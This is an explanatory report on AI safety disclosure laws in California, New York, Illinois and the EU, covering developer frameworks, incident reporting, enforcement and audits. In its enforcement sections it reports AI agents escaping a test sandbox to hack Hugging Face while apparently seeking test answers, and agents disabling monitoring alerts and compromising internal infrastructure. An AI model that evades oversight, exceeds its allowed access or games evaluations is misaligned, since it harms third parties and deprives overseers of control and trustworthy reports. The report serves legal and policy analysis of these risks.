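# Corporate governance and liability of AI developers under safety disclosure laws

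## What do the safety disclosure laws require?

AI safety disclosure laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the government. California enacted the first such US law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act). The European Union's AI Act, which is much broader, imposes overlapping duties on developers of general-purpose models. The laws apply to a small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and mainly address mass-casualty weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control.

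The three American laws require a developer to write its own safety framework, publish it, follow it and speak truthfully about it. The framework states how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. None of the laws limits how dangerous a model may be or specifies which tests it must pass. If a company's framework provides for outside testing before every release, a release without it breaks the law, but the same release may be lawful if the framework provides for outside testing only "where appropriate". The company therefore sets much of the legal standard itself, and the framework now binds the whole firm, though a policy team might once have drafted such a document as a statement of good intentions.

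John Bailey defends this arrangement in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Bailey argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so compulsory transparency is the right place to begin.

### SB 53, clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a general AI model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer can cross the threshold by modifying a model that started below it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar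 year, so a small laboratory can count as large because of its parent company's revenue.

Most of the Act turns on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specified things in that incident:

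- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The thresholds are high enough that the Act does not cover most of the harms people now blame on chatbots, such as the death of a single user.

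A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- the use of national, international and industry standards;
- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- mitigations, in light of the results of those assessments;
- review of assessments and mitigations before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the firm;
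- the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updates to the framework, and the test for when a modified model needs fresh disclosures;
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and in effect the model itself) against outsiders and insiders;
- the identification of critical safety incidents and the response to them;
- internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out these processes;
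- catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The governance item, the Act's main connection to corporate law, requires only that a developer describe its internal governance. It does not require a board committee, a responsible officer or certification by the chief executive. A framework could satisfy it whether a vice-president or the full board signs off on risk assessments.

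The law covers models that developers use internally. A developer can put a model to work on its own code and research long before any customer sees it, and a model that evades control inside the company is dangerous even if it is not for sale. A large frontier developer must address internal use in its framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The public does not see them because they are exempt from the California Public Records Act.

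The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act does not forbid a company from weakening its commitments, provided that it publishes the change and the reason for it.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may include all this in the "system card" or "model card", the technical document that developers commonly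 publish alongside a model.

SB 53 also prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such statements about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is still a violation. Because the exemption applies only to statements, a developer that departs from its framework through an honest mistake has still failed to comply with it, although severity affects the size of the penalty.

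Companies may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer initially decides what is necessary, but the five-year rule preserves the full text in case someone later has the power to demand it.

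The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. A large frontier developer becomes liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident also breaks the law, but doesn't face the Act's civil penalty. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether six months of skipped tests would be one violation or dozens. That count could matter more to a company than the $1 million maximum, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large".

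### Which incidents must a developer report?

Both tiers of developer must report critical safety incidents. The statutory definition has four limbs:

1. Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
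4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception part of the definition can apply before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's strongest model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The Act's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also covers weight thefts that cause property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not expand the duty to report.

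The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The state's reporting form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 1, 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about them.

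The definition proved narrow within a year. In 2026 an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the event, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, the Act's author, called that a mistake. Under the statutory text, an intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only as deception, and a model that attacks a third party has not necessarily deceived its own developer.

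### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed it closely. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, along with the ten framework topics and the good-faith exception. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three statutes together a de facto national compliance standard. The table compares them with the EU AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice.

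| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold |
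| **Incident deadlines** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Board or senior management** | Framework describes internal governance; officers and directors receive internal whistleblower disclosures quarterly | Framework describes internal governance "in detail" | As in California; the auditor also assesses the role of senior personnel | Act: no specific duty. Code: allocates risk responsibilities to the management body and others |
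| **Outside audit** | None | None | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 | No yearly compliance audit; Code provides for independent model evaluators, with exceptions |
| **Whistleblower rules** | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers | None in the Act | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers | EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report infringements |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the Act | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency administers the Act | European Commission, through its AI Office |
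| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Private right of action** | None for disclosure breaches; covered employees may sue over retaliation | The Act creates none | The Act creates none; the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies | The Act creates none for damages |
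| **Dates** | In force since January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |

The difference a company will notice first is the deadline for reporting incidents. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. A developer that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

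New York and Illinois also have something close to a registration system. From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its contacts and its major owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty. New York's office can also make rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting requirements, a power that SB 53 does not give to California's Office of Emergency Services.

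Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of compliance. Two 2026 California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, provide for auditing standards and a state registry of AI auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Both states require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. California's requirement is in the Labor Code provisions of SB 53, though Davis Wright Tremaine treats the Illinois channel as an advance on California's approach.

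All three state laws allow a federal standard to replace some or all of their requirements. In California and New York, a developer can meet the incident-reporting duties by complying with a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois extends this option to its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable outside audits. Congress has not enacted such a standard. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft, the Great American AI Act, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes as essentially a proposal to make the three-state regime federal.

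The EU AI Act applies to a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Once training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply regardless of what the provider has promised. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The American laws go further in requiring developers to publish their safety protocols, which the EU Act does not. UC Davis'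 *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* draws this contrast between the EU Act and SB 53.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific measures. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while a company that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories write a framework, prepare a report on each model, and give both to the AI Office. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay": two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other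 serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must therefore report the theft of model weights to the European regulator within five days, whereas SB 53 does not require a report until someone is injured.

The Code is also much more specific than any of the state laws about who inside a company does what. It uses the European term "management body", which covers both the board that supervises a company and the executives who run it. Signatories divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

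- Oversight of the whole risk process goes to a committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks goes to the executives whose business creates them, for example the head of research or of product.
- Support and monitoring go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
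- Assurance, meaning an independent check that the process works, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the supervisory level.

Under the Code, a company that follows this model is presumed to comply, but a signatory may use a different model if its structure calls for one. The management body must also ensure that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories also commit to a "healthy risk culture" in which employees can raise concerns without retaliation.

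The most important feature of the Code's model is that it separates risk ownership from monitoring. Under SB 53, a company could lawfully describe a system in which the executive who wants to ship a model also decides whether it is safe, which the Code's model does not allow. A breach of the Code is not in itself a breach of American corporate law. But a company that has told EU regulators which committee oversees systemic risk would find it hard to tell a Delaware court that no one was responsible for overseeing it.

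### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

California first tried a much more direct form of regulation with SB 1047, which Senator Wiener carried through the legislature in 2024. The bill covered models above the same 10^26 threshold that had also cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing those harms. The bill also required yearly outside audits and tied penalties for harmful violations to the cost of the computing power used in training. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing among other things that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

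Newsom then convened a group of academics, whose work appeared as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its principles follow an ethos of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this evidence dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check what the companies claim.

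In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 and based it on the group's recommendations, as the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The law omits the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits and the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The only trace of the duty of reasonable care is in the legislative findings, which state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". That sentence creates no enforceable duty, but plaintiffs will probably quote it.

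New York's law lost much the same provisions when it was amended. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the amended Act contains no such bar. The amendment, which the governor signed in March 2026, also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

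SB 53 has well-developed provisions for the "trust" part of "trust but verify", but weaker ones for verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a model or demand the underlying tests. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support the approach, conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Governor Newsom seems to have moved in that direction. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop safety regulations for AI.

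### Four kinds of legal exposure

American statutes now contain little direct regulation of AI developers, so a developer's legal risk comes from several other bodies of law, and courts have tried almost none of the possible claims. To distinguish these claims, suppose a developer commits in its framework to have outside experts test every model's ability to conduct cyberattacks before release. The company skips the test to meet a launch date and states publicly that it followed its framework. The model later attacks a hospital network without human supervision, and patients die.

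Public authorities could seek penalties from the company. An attorney general would need to prove that the company broke its own framework or made a misleading statement about compliance. The violation was complete when the company released the model without the test, though the deaths would be relevant to its severity. The penalties in the United States are small for a company of this size, but in Europe a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined $300 million for breaching its duties under the AI Act.

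Shareholders seeking to hold directors liable would normally bring a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. For a Delaware corporation, the central question would be whether the directors breached their duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to learn of serious risks and violations and to respond to them. Showing that the company broke the law would not be enough to prove a breach. The disclosure statutes do not create this claim, but they require documents, including quarterly whistleblower reports, that could show what the directors knew.

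Investors could sue on their own behalf for losses they suffered by relying on misleading statements when buying shares. Their case would concern the difference between what the company told the market and what it was doing, and the fall in the share price when the truth came out. SB 53 does not prevent these claims, because its exclusion of lost share value from "property" applies only for the purposes of that Act.

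The patients' families would sue for injury, most likely in negligence or product liability. They would have to prove that the skipped test, or some defect in the model, caused the deaths, which may be difficult when a hospital's own security was also poor. The state disclosure laws don't let them sue simply because the company broke its framework. But all three preserve existing rights and remedies, so ordinary injury law still applies. A court would have to decide how far a company's published framework is evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

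## How are the laws enforced, and who checks what companies disclose?

No court has yet decided a case under SB 53. Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for its penalties, and he had two obvious occasions to do so in 2026. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in November, but the title page of his complaint cites consumer protection and nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

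### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's capabilities in several fields, and a "High" rating triggers extra safeguards. In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, OpenAI described this as the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and applied the rating as a precaution.

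The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity capability, to stop them from working against their developer, for instance by deceiving it, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

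OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the system card.

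The two sides disagreed about the wording and the facts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI was responsible for fixing any ambiguity before the launch. On the facts, OpenAI relied on "proxy evaluations", which measure something related to autonomy, and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

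OpenAI handled uncertainty somewhat inconsistently. It could not be certain that the model was below the cybersecurity threshold, so it assumed that the model was above it. It had no definitive test of autonomy either, but concluded that the model fell short. Each choice may be defensible by itself. But if the safeguards are required only when both conditions are met, as OpenAI maintains, a company that assumes the first is met but not the second ends up without the safeguards.

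SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, but the law has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework and doesn't assign that job to any agency. In court, each side would probably have a familiar argument. The state could argue that courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. The developer could argue that courts are reluctant to penalize anyone who lacked fair notice of what the law required, though this is a strange argument from a company that wrote the rule itself. It's hard to predict which argument would prevail.

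If OpenAI's statement in the system card narrowed the framework, OpenAI should have published the change as a modification and justified it, but if the statement only explained what the framework had always meant, there was no change to publish. Any company in this position therefore has a strong reason to call its new wording a clarification.

The good-faith exception would help OpenAI only against a charge that it had falsely claimed to comply. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have broken the duty to follow its framework even if it sincerely believed it had complied. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little more than that a company follow a plan it chooses itself, and can change as needed, and be honest about it.

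Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no action on the complaint since. OpenAI's reading of its framework stands for now because no one with the power to challenge it has publicly done so. The issue came up again after the July incident, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale use of models inside the company.

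### Why the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its software had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's servers, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the cybersecurity skills of the software, a group of AI agents that carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Bonta later said that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days.

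Pho reported that the state considered the incident to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the statutory definition is easy to apply. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and no deaths or injuries have been reported. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but that alone does not qualify under the Act. Access to five datasets also falls far short of the deaths or damage that define a catastrophic risk.

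The last category is deception of the developer, where the answer is less clear. This category requires no injury, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. In a report of August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. But bypassing controls is different from deceiving the people who built them, and the episode began inside an evaluation. A lawyer arguing for disclosure could answer that OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking within the test environment, not escape from it, and that hundreds of agents attacking a real company is good evidence of increased risk. That argument is reasonable, but the state's reading fits the statute's wording better.

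A later disclosure comes closer to the statutory wording. According to the complaint that Boone describes, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this by deceiving its developer during ordinary work, the developer might well have to report it. The public cannot find out whether any company has made such a report, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

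An incident that falls below the reporting threshold may still involve a violation. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover the risks of using models internally, and the developer must follow that framework whether or not anyone is hurt. Bonta could therefore ask whether OpenAI followed its framework during the July test, even though the company had no duty to report what happened.

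OpenAI had a stronger case for notifying the European Commission of the incident than for notifying California, where it has its headquarters. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act. OpenAI did disclose it to the Commission's AI Office. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured.

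Bastians and Herbosch also warn that future incidents may fall outside the European duty. One possible gap is the Act's research exemption, which some lawyers argue covers the testing of unreleased models, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. If they are right, the European rules are weakest during development, when the July incident happened.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, a month after the incident, OpenAI's global affairs team used LinkedIn to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against the year before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes this as the first call by a major AI laboratory to change the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning behavior that could get a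 model past an outside organization's defenses and expose that organization's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

This would close the gap that the July incident exposed, since an intrusion would count whether or not it injured anyone. But the definition is still narrow, and might not cover a model that uses another company's computers without touching confidential data, or one that damages only its developer's systems. Both cases are plausible, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents were misusing third parties' resources in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

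*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought OpenAI's request might also protect its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the new safeguards. OpenAI said that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that has already accepted those burdens has an interest in its rivals facing them too. Still, the statute has this gap whatever OpenAI's motives were, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement.

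### Investigations, and a lawsuit under older laws

A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand transparency about the incident. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena as part of its own investigation into what it called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Alabama has no frontier disclosure law, so its Attorney General had to rely on other powers.

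California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face hack. He already had a binding agreement with the company, signed when it restructured in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If that account is accurate, California has been able to require a specific governance structure at OpenAI, whereas SB 53 only requires a developer to describe whatever structure it has.

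California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes it as part of a continuing investigation of incidents that resulted from the operations of OpenAI and its models. The subpoena matters because the Office of Emergency Services cannot demand the evidence behind the incident reports it receives. Bonta's general investigative powers partly make up for this, but he has to open an investigation before he can use them.

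California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted safeguards while it experimented with its models, and assured the public that it kept these sessions under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging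 Face told it about the attack.

In the allegation closest to the disclosure laws, Bonta claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, after telling the public about only 27 of those cases. Nobody outside the case can yet tell whether both figures are based on the same definition of an incident, or whether OpenAI had a legitimate reason to leave some out. A trial would have to settle both questions before the gap could prove that OpenAI misled anyone.

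OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and its stronger safeguards. The fact that other labs have identified the same problem may persuade some people that the suit is unfair, but it isn't much of a defense. Even if several companies run unsafe tests, each is responsible for its own tests and for what it told the public about them.

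The state can use these older laws without meeting a minimum number of victims or a $1 billion threshold. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so the state can also use it to pursue breaches of other statutes, which in principle could include SB 53. The most important difference is in the remedies. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, while Bonta is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up related profits. If he wins, a judge could impose substantive rules on how the company tests its models, rules that the legislature chose not to impose in SB 53.

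The civil penalties are harder to estimate because they depend on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once each against two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every user who received a misleading assurance, the total could be enormous.

The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The court has not ruled on any of these claims. At least eight states have brought separate suits over harm to ChatGPT's users.

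Two larger authorities may follow. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was reportedly about to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. The European investigations would carry more financial risk because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

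### Who should check, and how?

These investigations began only after Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and OpenAI announced it. To learn of problems earlier, a regulator needs regular information and people who can judge it. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, whose Carnegie study supports SB 53's approach, say that California must still decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort through information about incidents as it implements the law. More detailed frameworks would have helped in the Codex dispute, which was about a condition that OpenAI spelled out only in the system card. Sorting incident reports is a lesser problem while the definition of an incident excludes events as serious as the one in July.

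Expertise is also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they suggest that the people who check frontier developers will often be former colleagues of the people who work for them.

Legislators increasingly want outside experts to check what companies disclose. According to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries are seeking mandatory AI audits, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

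### What will an Illinois audit test?

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which must undergo one every year from January 1, 2028. Because the legal duty falls on the developer, it will have to hire the auditor and presumably pay for the audit, much as a listed company pays the accountants who examine its books. A familiar weakness of this arrangement is that an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

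*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit verifies whether the developer complied with its own published framework. It does not evaluate the model's capabilities or whether the framework's safeguards are good enough. A company could therefore pass every year with a weak framework, or fail by missing a single step of a demanding one.

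If the audit had covered the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor could have used internal records to check that OpenAI ran its tests and consulted its Safety Advisory Group. But to decide whether the company had complied, the auditor would also have had to decide whether a High cybersecurity rating was enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards. That would have been an improvement on what happened, because someone outside the company would have had to reach a conclusion and sign it. However, the auditor could have accepted OpenAI's interpretation as reasonable, and that conclusion would not have bound the Midas Project or a court.

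An audit is useful only if the commitments it tests are specific enough to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights observes that several developers publish frameworks with statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor cannot find a breach of that statement, because a company complies with it whether or not it consults anyone. Before 2028, developers can reword their firmer promises in the same way. The center wants them to publish concrete frameworks, with internal processes that an auditor can verify, and thinks states should eventually set standards for what an adequate framework contains.

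Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, but trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audit requirement as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established auditing methods or agreed safety standards. The center replies that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop these, and that checking compliance is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. The second reply is stronger, because an auditor can confirm that a promised test took place without first settling which tests the whole industry should run. The first is less certain, because a deadline may create demand for auditors without making them competent. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in the original RAISE Act, but it was dropped in later negotiations, so for now there will be no other state to compare with Illinois.

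Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for frontier AI. The center suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. This guidance could usefully cover auditors' access to internal records and who reads the results. An audit report that only management sees may help the company fix its mistakes, but it does little for a regulator or investor who wants to know whether the published framework describes what the company does.

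### The White House commitments

In September 2026, leading developers also made non-binding safety commitments to the White House. Duball reported in early October that companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Donald Trump. Breaking one of the commitments does not in itself violate any statute.

Voluntary commitments could still acquire legal force indirectly. If a large frontier developer copies a commitment into its safety framework, SB 53 requires it to comply. If it tells customers that it is keeping a commitment when it isn't, the FTC or a state attorney general might treat that as deception under ordinary consumer protection law. A cautious company can avoid both risks by wording the commitment in general terms and saying little about how it carries it out, but that would leave outsiders with little to check.

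### California's proposal to put evaluators inside companies

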